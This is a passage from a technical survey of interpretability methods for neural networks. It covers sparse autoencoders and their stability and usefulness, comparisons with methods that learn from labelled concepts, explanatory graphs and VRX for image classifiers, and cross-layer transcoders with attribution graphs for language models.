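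The user needs no labeled concepts to train a sparse autoencoder, but does need a very large number of activations. Leask and colleagues trained their autoencoders on a layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using 300 million tokens. The layer has 768 activations per token, or about 230 billion in total. Other researchers have used 8 billion tokens for a model of similar size.

The user also chooses the layer, the number of features and the sparsity, and needs enough computing power to try several combinations. TopK lets the user set the number of active features directly. In versions that use λ, the user has to guess which value will give the desired number, train the autoencoder, and adjust λ if the guess was wrong. After training, a person or a language model has to describe what each feature responds to.

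A user can skip the training by downloading a set of trained sparse autoencoders, such as Gemma Scope, which covers Google's Gemma 2 models. The publisher has already chosen which layers they cover, how large they are and what data they were trained on.

Some features may also go unused. A feature that never activates does not affect the rebuilt activations, so training cannot improve it by reducing the reconstruction error. TopK autoencoders usually have an extra loss term that trains inactive features, typically 512 of them, to rebuild whatever the active ones missed. Because features can go unused, the size of a dictionary (the full set of features) is only an upper limit on how many concepts it can describe.

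### How much the features cover

To measure fidelity in a language model, researchers replace a layer's activations with the rebuilt ones and check how well the model still predicts the next token. The usual score has the same form as the completeness score, with prediction loss in place of accuracy:

loss recovered = (loss with a baseline − loss with rebuilt activations) / (loss with the baseline − original loss).

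The baseline replaces every activation either with zero or with its average. Leask and colleagues report both for one layer of GPT-2.

| Features | Active per token | Mean squared error | Loss recovered, zeros as baseline | Loss recovered, averages as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.955 | 0.937 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.971 | 0.958 |
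| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.978 | 0.967 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.980 | 0.970 |

Increasing the number of features 128-fold reduced the unrecovered share from 8.5 to 2.0 per cent, but the last doubling reduced it by only 0.2 points. The reconstruction error fell proportionally less, to 42 per cent of its value for the smallest dictionary. Much of what the features miss therefore has little effect on next-token prediction, at least on average.

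A score of 0.98 is also less impressive than it looks, because the baseline is a language model with one layer set to zero, which predicts very badly. If the original loss were 3 and the loss with zeros were 13, a score of 0.98 would mean a loss of 3.2. The model would then give the correct next token a probability about 18 per cent lower, on average, than the original model did.

Larger dictionaries also contain concepts that smaller ones lack. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found that a larger autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, had features for individual chemical elements that a smaller one didn't represent. Leask and colleagues found another example in GPT-2, where a dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure" and a dictionary with 768 had nothing close to it. The smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 on inputs without the phrase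 to 3.29 on inputs with it, a bigger increase than the larger dictionary's, from 2.23 to 2.52.

To measure how common such gaps are, the team added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, one at a time, which they call stitching. Adding a feature improves the reconstruction if it carries information the smaller autoencoder lacks, but makes it worse if that information is already there, because it is then included twice. Features whose cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller autoencoder was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 features, 657 were below that threshold.

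Some of what an autoencoder fails to rebuild in the activations consists of concepts that a larger dictionary would have named, rather than noise. Other parts may have a shape that single directions describe badly. Leask and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Engels and colleagues that a group of GPT-2 features rebuilds the names of the weekdays as a cycle. A cycle needs at least two dimensions, so no single feature can represent the position in the week.

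The remainder also matters when someone edits a feature to see what it does. The usual procedure subtracts the rebuilt activations from the originals to get the remainder, changes the feature, rebuilds the activations, and adds the remainder back. This keeps reconstruction error from damaging the model. But if part of a concept is in the remainder, switching off the concept's feature leaves that part in place, and the concept will seem less important than it is.

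### Features that split, merge and absorb one another

Many researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the network's own units. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't break down into smaller parts). The missing features show that smaller dictionaries are incomplete. The changes in existing features as the dictionary grows are evidence against uniqueness and atomicity.

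A single feature in a small autoencoder can split into several in a larger one. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, in a small autoencoder. A larger one had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. The number of concepts a user reports for the same network can therefore depend on the size of the autoencoder.

Features can also merge, because sparsity favours combinations. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with room for nine can instead have a feature for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one has to be active. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it has no feature for "blue".

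Leask and colleagues tested for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It had 2,304 features and used about four of them to approximate each of the 49,152 directions. The direction for "Albert Einstein" broke down into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check the breakdowns, the team gave a language model descriptions of the parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. But the second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so these parts left out much of what distinguishes one feature from another.

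Absorption is harder for a user to notice. One feature may respond to words that start with L, while another responds to "lion". Since "lion" always starts with L, the second feature's direction can include that information, and the first feature can stay at zero on "lion", which makes the activations sparser. A user who named the first feature "starts with L" will find that it works on most words but fails on "lion", and won't be able to tell why from the name.

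Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right and advise users to try several for their task. This can work when the task has a measurable result, but someone who wants a list of what the network has learned gets a different list at each size.

### Different features from different starting points

Training begins from random weights, which are set by a random seed. If features were the network's own units, two runs that differ only in the seed should find the same features. An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds.

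Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two autoencoders from separate runs to maximise their average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each shared 42 per cent of their features. For the much larger Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features shared 30 per cent.

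Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased when the autoencoders had more features or more of them were active at once. Autoencoders that penalise the sum of the feature values overlapped more than TopK autoencoders, and earlier studies that reported over 90 per cent overlap had used the penalised type with fewer features.

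Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its behaviour well. The feature paired with it in the second autoencoder responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A user who had trained only the second autoencoder might never have learned that the network represents those country names.

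Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at which features recur across training runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature from one run had a counterpart in the other 95. The average was about 75 per cent, well above Paulo and Belrose's figures. However, the two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder directions to match.

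The average combines many features that reappeared in nearly every run with a smaller group that reappeared in almost none, and few features fell in between. Features that reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs activated on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.18 per cent for those that reappeared in at most 5 per cent of runs. The rarely recurring features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. The word "substring" occurred in 39 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for the stable features.

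The team then switched features off, removing four unstable features for every stable one to allow for the difference in activity. Even so, removing the unstable features hardly changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. Dependence on the seed therefore matters less for explaining outputs than the figure of 30 per cent suggests. It remains a problem for anyone cataloguing what a layer represents, who could easily miss the Supreme Court citations.

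Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs occupy much the same region of the activation space, even though the individual directions differ. This could happen with the weekdays, for example. If their activations form a circle in a plane, one run might learn three directions 120 degrees apart, and another might learn three directions halfway between those. Each direction is then 60 degrees from the nearest one in the other run, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match. But either set can reconstruct every point in the plane without negative coefficients, so both runs capture the same plane and the choice of directions within it is arbitrary.

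A user with enough computing power can make the features more repeatable. The team pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new autoencoder from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it rebuilt the activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder. But repeatable features aren't necessarily the network's own units, because the same error could appear in every run. The team also cites work in which autoencoders produced features with plausible descriptions even when trained on networks that had random weights and so had learned nothing.

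### Comparisons with labelled examples

If autoencoder features are good concepts, they should be useful for detecting a concept or changing a model's behaviour. Both tasks can also be done using labelled examples, and two studies from early 2025 compared the two approaches.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. They took the concepts from existing descriptions of Gemma Scope features, so each concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it. A language model wrote texts containing each concept, and the methods that learn from labelled data had 144 examples per concept, half of which contained it. The team reports that these examples cost less than a cent per concept.

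In the detection test, each method scored new texts for the presence of the concept. Some of these texts used a related word in a different sense. Performance is again measured by the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing. In the steering test, the goal was to make the model include the concept in its answers. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score combines the three ratings and falls sharply if any of them is low.

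| Method | Labelled examples | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in words | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | Yes | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between the average activations | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching description | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with the labelled examples | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
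| Counting words in the text | Yes | 0.914 | not tested |

The difference between averages, which is the simplest way to build a concept vector, beat the autoencoder on both tests. When the team picked features using labelled examples instead of the descriptions, the autoencoder's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, almost as high as those of the labelled methods. The dictionary usually had a suitable feature, but the description pointed to the wrong one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions were often too shallow and partly caused the low score.

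Two other rows give reason for caution about the test. Counting words detected concepts nearly as well as the best methods without using the network, so detection depended largely on vocabulary. The linear classifier detected concepts very well but was worse than the autoencoder at steering. Detecting a concept well therefore doesn't ensure that a direction has much effect on the model.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers trained on labeled examples work better with autoencoder features than with raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they found the features whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a linear classifier on 16 or 128 of them. They compared these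 classifiers with five standard methods that used the activations of Gemma 2 9B directly.

Picking each side's best classifier by its test score would favour the side with more classifiers. The team therefore imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that scores best on separate validation data, and only then checks its test score. Adding the autoencoder classifiers to the available methods changed the practitioner's choice in 14 of the 113 tasks and slightly lowered the average test score.

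The autoencoder gave no advantage on average when examples were few or unreliable, even though it might be expected to help more in those conditions. The team tried as few as two training examples, classes as uneven as 5 to 95, and up to half the labels flipped at random. When the test data differed from the training data, the autoencoder classifiers often did worse. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 after translation into French because it didn't activate on the French phrase at all. Someone who had named it "mentions of living rooms" would have described its behaviour in English well but misidentified the concept.

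Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a small advantage for autoencoders by using each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni's team switched to the highest value, the share of tasks the autoencoder won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. That share fell to 8.7 per cent when the team also gave the standard methods a good way to use the whole text, so the earlier advantage may have come mainly from comparing autoencoders with a weak alternative. The team also compared eight autoencoder designs released between 2023 and 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement.

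These results are evidence against using autoencoders to detect known concepts, but weaker evidence about whether the features are real. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a network's true features might give a classifier little advantage over raw activations, since a linear classifier trained on labeled data can find a useful direction in those activations.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) gave a partial reply to AxBench in *Steering LLMs?*. They suspected that the features were better than their descriptions, so they replaced the descriptions with tags, such as "baseball", that Stack Exchange users had given their own posts. For each feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it activated, and looked for the tag that best matched the posts where that share was high. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's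 output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

With these pairs, steering on several forums scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. Steering closed most of the gap with prompting on the rating for including the concept. Leaving out the filter for features' effect on the output made only a modest difference, so features chosen only for matching a tag also tended to push the model towards that topic.

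The comparison with LoRA favours the autoencoder's features, because the LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts, not the new tags. Prompting also worked better on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, which suggests that the tags were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, while AxBench sampled its concepts from the whole list. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept, so this probably doesn't explain the difference. The result still shows that some features have the effect a well-chosen name describes. But to find them, the user has to supply labelled posts, which an autoencoder was meant to make unnecessary.

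### Concepts nobody specified

Defenders of autoencoders can answer that these tests don't address the method's main purpose, which is to find concepts that no one has specified in advance. Every task above supplied the concept, which a concept vector requires. Wu and colleagues note that the labelled methods have this requirement, and they suggest that the two approaches can complement each other.

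Kantamneni and colleagues found two examples of this. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature kept activating on sentences labelled grammatical, many of which contained mistakes. A vote by three language models on 1,000 sentences differed from a quarter of the labels. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single feature was more accurate than an ordinary classifier trained on those labels. In a collection of human and ChatGPT texts, the feature that best separated the two responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so a detector could do well without learning anything about style.

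The team showed that an ordinary classifier could also have led to both findings. For the second finding, they ran a classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most to punctuation. But they had already made both discoveries with the autoencoder, so they knew what to look for. They also concede that a single classifier can reveal only one overall pattern, while a set of features can show several separate ones. Both examples started from a labelled collection, so neither tests the hardest case, in which someone has no labels and can't train a classifier.

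Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applies a sparse autoencoder to a vision network without labels for the parts of the pictures. The network, a ConvNeXt-Tiny, sorts photographs into 70 families of aircraft with 92.2 per cent accuracy. Its last stage before the final averaging produces 768 activations at each of 49 locations, so the 8,000 training pictures gave 392,000 vectors of activations. An autoencoder with 8,192 features reconstructed the activations from the test pictures, capturing 99.8 per cent of their variation.

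Sharma ranked the features by how strongly they activated, set aside the top 100 for inspection, and chose eight that looked meaningful and differed from one another. One responded mostly to the struts between the wings of biplanes, another to the windows of business jets, and another to the fairings that cover the flap mechanism under a wing. Someone listing aircraft concepts for TCAV might well have left the fairings out. None of the eight responded to only one concept. Two responded mostly to rear landing gear and sometimes to nearby parts. The 50 strongest examples for one of these showed only Boeing 737s, and those for the other showed only Dash 8s. The autoencoder seems to have split "landing gear" by type of aircraft, so a user looking for a general landing gear feature would instead find separate features for different aircraft.

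To test whether the features matter, Sharma blurred the part of each picture where a feature was strongest and the area around it. This changed the predicted family in 22.0 per cent of cases, compared with 4.5 per cent for a random area of the same size. Sharma then set the feature to zero everywhere in the picture, and no prediction changed. The score for the correct family fell by 0.098 on average, compared with 4.503 for the blurring.

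The blurring covers up to 9 of the 49 locations and removes everything visible there, so it shows that the area matters but not that the named part does. A heat map might have picked out the same area. Suppressing the feature tests the concept more directly, and doing so had almost no effect for these eight features. Sharma attributes this to the network spreading its evidence over many features and locations. If so, removing one feature at a time will underrate a concept, just as erasing a zebra's stripes would underrate the stripes if the network could also recognise the zebra by its mane and the grass. Sharma proposes suppressing groups of related features together, but someone must first decide which features belong to the same concept.

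## Training a graph to stand in for the network

A list of concepts with a score for each doesn't show how the concepts depend on one another. Some researchers record these relations in a graph, where each node stands for a concept and each edge for a relation between two concepts. They fit the graph to a trained network and then study the graph in place of the network.

### Splitting a unit into object parts

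An explanatory graph gives a unit several nodes instead of the one label that Network Dissection gives it, ideally with one node for each object part that activates the unit, such as a horse's head and neck. The graph also covers weaker activations.

In *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018) assume that if a peak in a unit's activation map comes from a real part of the object, other units should respond to neighbouring parts at about the same distance and in the same direction in every picture. For example, a horse's ear is always close to its face. A peak caused by background has no such regular neighbours, so the method treats it as noise.

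The graph has one layer for each convolutional layer that the user selects. Edges connect each node to 15 nodes in the layer above, and each edge records the usual displacement between the two parts. Learning runs from the top layer down:

1. In the highest selected layer, fit each node to a typical position in the picture.
2. In every training picture, find the activation that best fits each node, judging by both its strength and its position. This gives the part's location in that picture.
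3. Move down one layer and give its nodes random positions. Calculate how well each node accounts for each activation, given the locations found in the layer above.
4. Shift each node's expected position to fit the activations better, and choose the 15 upper nodes that best predict where it will be. Repeat this step and the calculation before it 20 times.
5. Find the locations of these nodes, then continue with the next layer down.

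The alternation between assigning activations and adjusting positions resembles expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way of fitting a mixture of bell curves. For a unit with N nodes, the probability of an activation at position p is

P(p) = Σ over V of P(V) × P(p | V),

where V runs over the N nodes and one extra component called "none", each with P(V) = 1/(N + 1). A strong activation counts as many activations at the same position. For a node V with M connected nodes V′ in the layer above,

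P(p | V) = γ × [Π over V′ of Normal(p; location of V′ + usual displacement from V′ to V, σ²)]^(1/M),

and for "none" it is γ × τ. Here γ is a scaling constant and σ is the spread of the bell curve. The user sets τ, which was 0.1 in the experiments.

Suppose a unit has two nodes, "ear" and "neck", and we measure positions along a line in units of σ. From the location of the face, the graph predicts the ear at 0 and the neck at 10. An activation at 1 has a density of 0.24 under "ear", almost 0 under "neck" and 0.1 under "none", so "ear" accounts for 0.24/0.34, or 71 per cent of it. An activation at 3 has a density of 0.004 under "ear" and still 0.1 under "none", so "none" accounts for 0.1/0.104, or 96 per cent.

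The "none" component keeps stray activations from distorting the nodes, but the formula does not test whether the network uses those activations. A texture such as a tiger's stripes can activate a unit almost anywhere on the body, with no fixed position relative to the face. In *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*, the longer version of the work, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) concede that textures are still hard to separate and call the graph "just a rough representation" of what the network has learned.

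### How well the nodes track parts

To test whether a node stays on the same part of the bird across pictures, the team measured its distance from the bird's head, back and tail as a fraction of the picture's diagonal. Location instability is the standard deviation of these distances across pictures, averaged over the three points. For VGG-16, it was 0.064 for the graph's nodes and 0.140 for the network's own units, or 32 and 70 pixels on a 300-by-400-pixel picture. The nodes also had lower instability than the units in the three other networks tested.

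This comparison favours the graph, because its learning procedure selects for steady positions. The team also measured only the 500 highest-scoring nodes. A graph for VGG-16 has 61,440 nodes (512 units in each of four layers, with 40 nodes per unit in two layers and 20 in the other two), so these were less than 1% of the total. The top 500 units of VGG-16 itself were about 12% of its roughly 4,200 convolutional units.

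A second test used the nodes to find animals' heads. The team marked the head in three pictures of each category, then used the nodes near the marks to predict where the head was in new pictures. Across 30 kinds of animal, the average normalised distance from the correct position was 0.125, compared with 0.184 for the best rival in the main comparison and 0.134 for an earlier method that used part labels to select its patterns. A stricter test required the predicted box to overlap sufficiently with the correct one. The graph's predictions met this standard for 39 per cent of heads and the best rival's for 32 per cent, though the graph doesn't estimate head size.

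The nodes are therefore useful for finding body parts when labels are scarce. But the graph can't show whether a part affects the network's classification, because it is learned only from the positions of activations, not the class score, and it stops before the network's final layers.

To build the graph, a user needs pictures of a single category, cropped to the object, but no part labels. Cropping is needed because the top layer's nodes have typical positions in the picture, and a horse has no typical position if it stands in the corner of one photograph and the centre of the next. The user also chooses the layers and the number of nodes per unit, and must mark a few examples to name any part. Zhang and colleagues trained or retrained each network on the chosen category before fitting the graph. This is a drawback for someone who wants to explain a network already in use, because the graph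 then describes the retrained version.

### Copying a classifier's answers

VRX, the framework that Ge and colleagues built around their filtered version of ACE, does use the classifier's output. It has five steps:

1. Find the most important concepts for each class by clustering, and store the average activations of each.
2. Cut a new picture into patches and match them to these concepts. A concept with no match gets a placeholder.
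3. Build one graph for each class of interest, so that a photograph of a fire engine gets a fire engine graph, an ambulance graph and so on. Edges run between all the concepts in a graph and carry their positions in the picture.
4. Train a graph network, a neural network in which connected nodes exchange information, to turn these graphs into the classifier's scores.
5. For each class score, calculate how much every concept and every edge contributed.

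In simplified form, the graph network updates the values of node i as

new values of i = W₁ × (old values of i) + Σ over j of eⱼᵢ × W₂ × (old values of j).

W₁ and W₂ are learned weights that all classes share. The number eⱼᵢ is learned separately for each class and indicates how much concept i depends on concept j.

Training reduces the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of scores. If the classifier gives 0.3 to fire engine, 0.6 to ambulance and 0.1 to school bus, and the graph network gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2. The team used 400 pictures of each class for training and 900 for testing. They also blanked out one concept at random in the training pictures, so the graph network had to copy how the classifier responded when a concept was missing.

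In one example, the classifier Xception misclassified a fire engine as an ambulance. VRX gave the patch showing the wheels a negative contribution to "fire engine". When the team replaced that patch with wheels from another fire engine, Xception gave the right answer. It still gave the wrong answer when they pasted in a random patch or replaced a patch that had a positive contribution.

They repeated this on 119 misclassified pictures.

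| Change to the pictures | Still misclassified |
|---|---|
| None | 119 |
| Poor concepts replaced with random patches | 117 |
| Good concepts replaced with other good ones | 115 |
| Repair guided by VRX | 5 |

This is good evidence that VRX finds places that matter to the classifier, because the test runs the classifier itself on changed pictures. It is weaker evidence for VRX's explanation of why they matter. Pasting a clear piece of a fire engine over an unclear one adds evidence for "fire engine", so a heat map that found the same weak spot might have led to the same repair. The team didn't compare VRX with a heat map in this test. They also attributed 108 of the 119 errors to both a concept and its position, so some guided repairs may have changed more of the picture than the controls did.

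Another experiment tested the graph's edges. The team trained a network on pictures of toy vehicles, with every bus in one pose, every military vehicle in another and every tank in a third. When the poses were mixed, the network classified half the pictures correctly. According to VRX, the parts in most of the misclassified pictures supported the correct class, but their arrangement counted against it. Adding 450 pictures of military vehicles in all three poses raised accuracy to 60 per cent, while adding 450 in the original pose didn't raise it. So VRX identified the right kind of fault, though the team had created the fault and knew what to look for.

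### Whether equal outputs mean equal reasoning

Ge and colleagues want the graph network to follow the same reasoning as the classifier. They argue that, because the graph network receives the picture as a graph of concepts, the problem "comes down to" making its outputs equal to the classifier's. That doesn't follow, because the outputs could match even if the classifier recognised fire engines by their red paint and the graph network recognised them by their ladders.

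| Picture | Classifier (red paint) | Graph network (ladder) |
|---|---|---|
| Red fire engine with a ladder | Fire engine | Fire engine |
| White ambulance | Not a fire engine | Not a fire engine |
| Red fire engine with the ladder hidden | Fire engine | Not a fire engine |
| White lorry with a ladder | Not a fire engine | Fire engine |

If the data contain only pictures like the first two, the explanation is wrong every time even though the outputs always agree. Blanking out concepts helps because hiding the ladder produces the third kind of picture, which reveals the difference.

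Training the graph network to match the classifier doesn't ensure that a node contains only the concept it is named after. In VRX, a node for "ladder" receives 2,048 activations from the matching patch, and these can include information about the colour of the paint. The graph network could then match the classifier exactly by using the colour, while the explanation would show the ladder as the reason. Concept bottleneck models have the same problem, known as leakage. If the classifier relies on something outside the discovered concepts, training also rewards the graph network for finding a substitute among them.

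Even if the graph matched the network on every possible input, the two might compute their outputs differently. For example, a program that computes (a + b) × (a − b) always gives the same result as one that computes a² − b², but for 5 and 3 the first multiplies 8 by 2, and the second subtracts 9 from 25. Telling them apart requires looking at the intermediate values or changing them. Setting a + b to zero in the first program makes its output zero, while the second program never computes a + b. VRX has no equivalent test, because Ge and colleagues copied only the classifier's final output and made their changes to the picture.

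### Replacing the layers of a language model

A transformer language model has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process the information at each token. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using a large set of sparse features in between. It therefore stands in for a step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that they performed at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

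Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a version developed at the AI company Anthropic, the cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ over k ≤ l of W_dec^(k→l) aᵏ.

Here xˡ is the list of activations at layer l, aˡ is the list of feature values, and ŷˡ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared error of the predictions, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features. The transcoder therefore has to match the model at every layer, which is much stricter than matching only the model's final answer.

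The user needs no concept labels, but training takes a lot of computation. The team estimates that a transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, would take about 3,800 hours to train on an H100, a graphics processor for AI work. Their largest transcoder had 30 million features and was built for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Its reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent, with an average of 235 features active per token. A transcoder with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model had an error of 11.5 per cent, with an average of 88 features active per token.

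Substituting these predictions for all the MLP outputs gives a replacement model. With the largest transcoder for the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The team had chosen prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with a probability below 80 per cent, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Still, a user who ran only the replacement model would often explain an answer the original didn't give.

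### Error nodes and attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes how the corrected version, called the local replacement model, adds the reconstruction error back so that every MLP output equals the original model's. These added errors are called error nodes. The local model also copies and holds fixed the original's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token receives from the others.

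An attribution graph then shows how the local model produces one output token. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. An edge's weight is the source's activation multiplied by a fixed connection strength, and the weights of the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold applies. If a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 4 from a "Texas" feature, 3 from a feature for naming capitals and 1 from an error node, its total is 8, and the eighth that comes from the error node is unexplained.

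These invented numbers are based on an example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In its graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the team suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

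That is much better evidence than a matching output, because it tests the intermediate step. A network that had only memorised "Dallas, Austin" would not be expected to answer "Sacramento".

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To produce such a clear diagram, a program first removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output, which typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For one prompt, where the model had to complete an acronym, the amount explained depended on the cut-off as follows:

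| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score in this table measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes, with removed nodes counted as errors. Yeh and colleagues defined a different score with the same name. A well-explained step raises the score here even if the chain then breaks off. The team's stricter replacement score counts only influence that a reader can follow all the way back to the prompt. Suppose 80 per cent of the influence on an output comes from one feature, and 75 per cent of the influence on that feature comes from the prompt, with error nodes supplying the rest each time. Then 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 per cent, leads back to the prompt. In a published example, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score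 was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, they were 0.78 and 0.37.

Someone then has to group the remaining features by hand. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the team merged the three into what they call a supernode. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Features are also often narrower than the concept a person has in mind. For example, the team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve.

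Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is rough and personal but unusually useful, because papers on concept methods seldom report how often the method gave its own developers nothing worth publishing. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a collaboration between Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, have replicated and extended the work, so others can now repeat the exercise.

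### Whether the mechanisms match

The local replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's output on the prompt it was built for, but, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, this is no evidence that the two work alike. The error nodes contain whatever is needed to make the outputs equal, just as keeping the remainder made the reconstruction exact in MCD. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly the two models respond when someone changes an intermediate value.

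They measured it in two ways. First, they removed features from the original model one at a time and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Then they made the same changes in the original and the local model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, and larger transcoders reproduced the size of the effects less accurately.

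For the problem 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly predicted which part of the calculation would fail when features were suppressed, but not what the wrong answer would be. The graph had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the size mostly intact, as predicted. The model then answered 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

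Some of the agreement in these tests is automatic. When Lindsey and colleagues changed a feature, they held the model's earlier layers at set values, so features there could respond only in the way the graph predicts. They therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. They also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

The design of the cross-layer transcoder can hide steps. Suppose a model computes D, which is active when A and B are both present, and then computes E in the next layer, which is active when D and C are both present. A faithful transcoder has one feature for D and another for E, and both are active when A, B and C are all present. But if the earlier layer already contains information about A, B and C, a single feature there could detect all three together and supply both outputs, since a cross-layer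 feature can write to later layers. Training penalises active features, so it favours this single feature over the two separate ones. The transcoder's predictions are just as accurate, but the step from D to E is missing from the graph.

In Boolean toy models with a known circuit, cross-layer transcoders do replace longer chains of features with shorter ones, and widely used sparsity penalties can encourage this. Preliminary evidence suggests similar discrepancies in real language models. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a possible case in their own work. On a prompt about capitals, separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain of Copenhagen features to features in the first layer, and the exchange with Denmark no longer appeared. The shorter graph is easier to read,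 but it is wrong if the original model does what the longer one shows.

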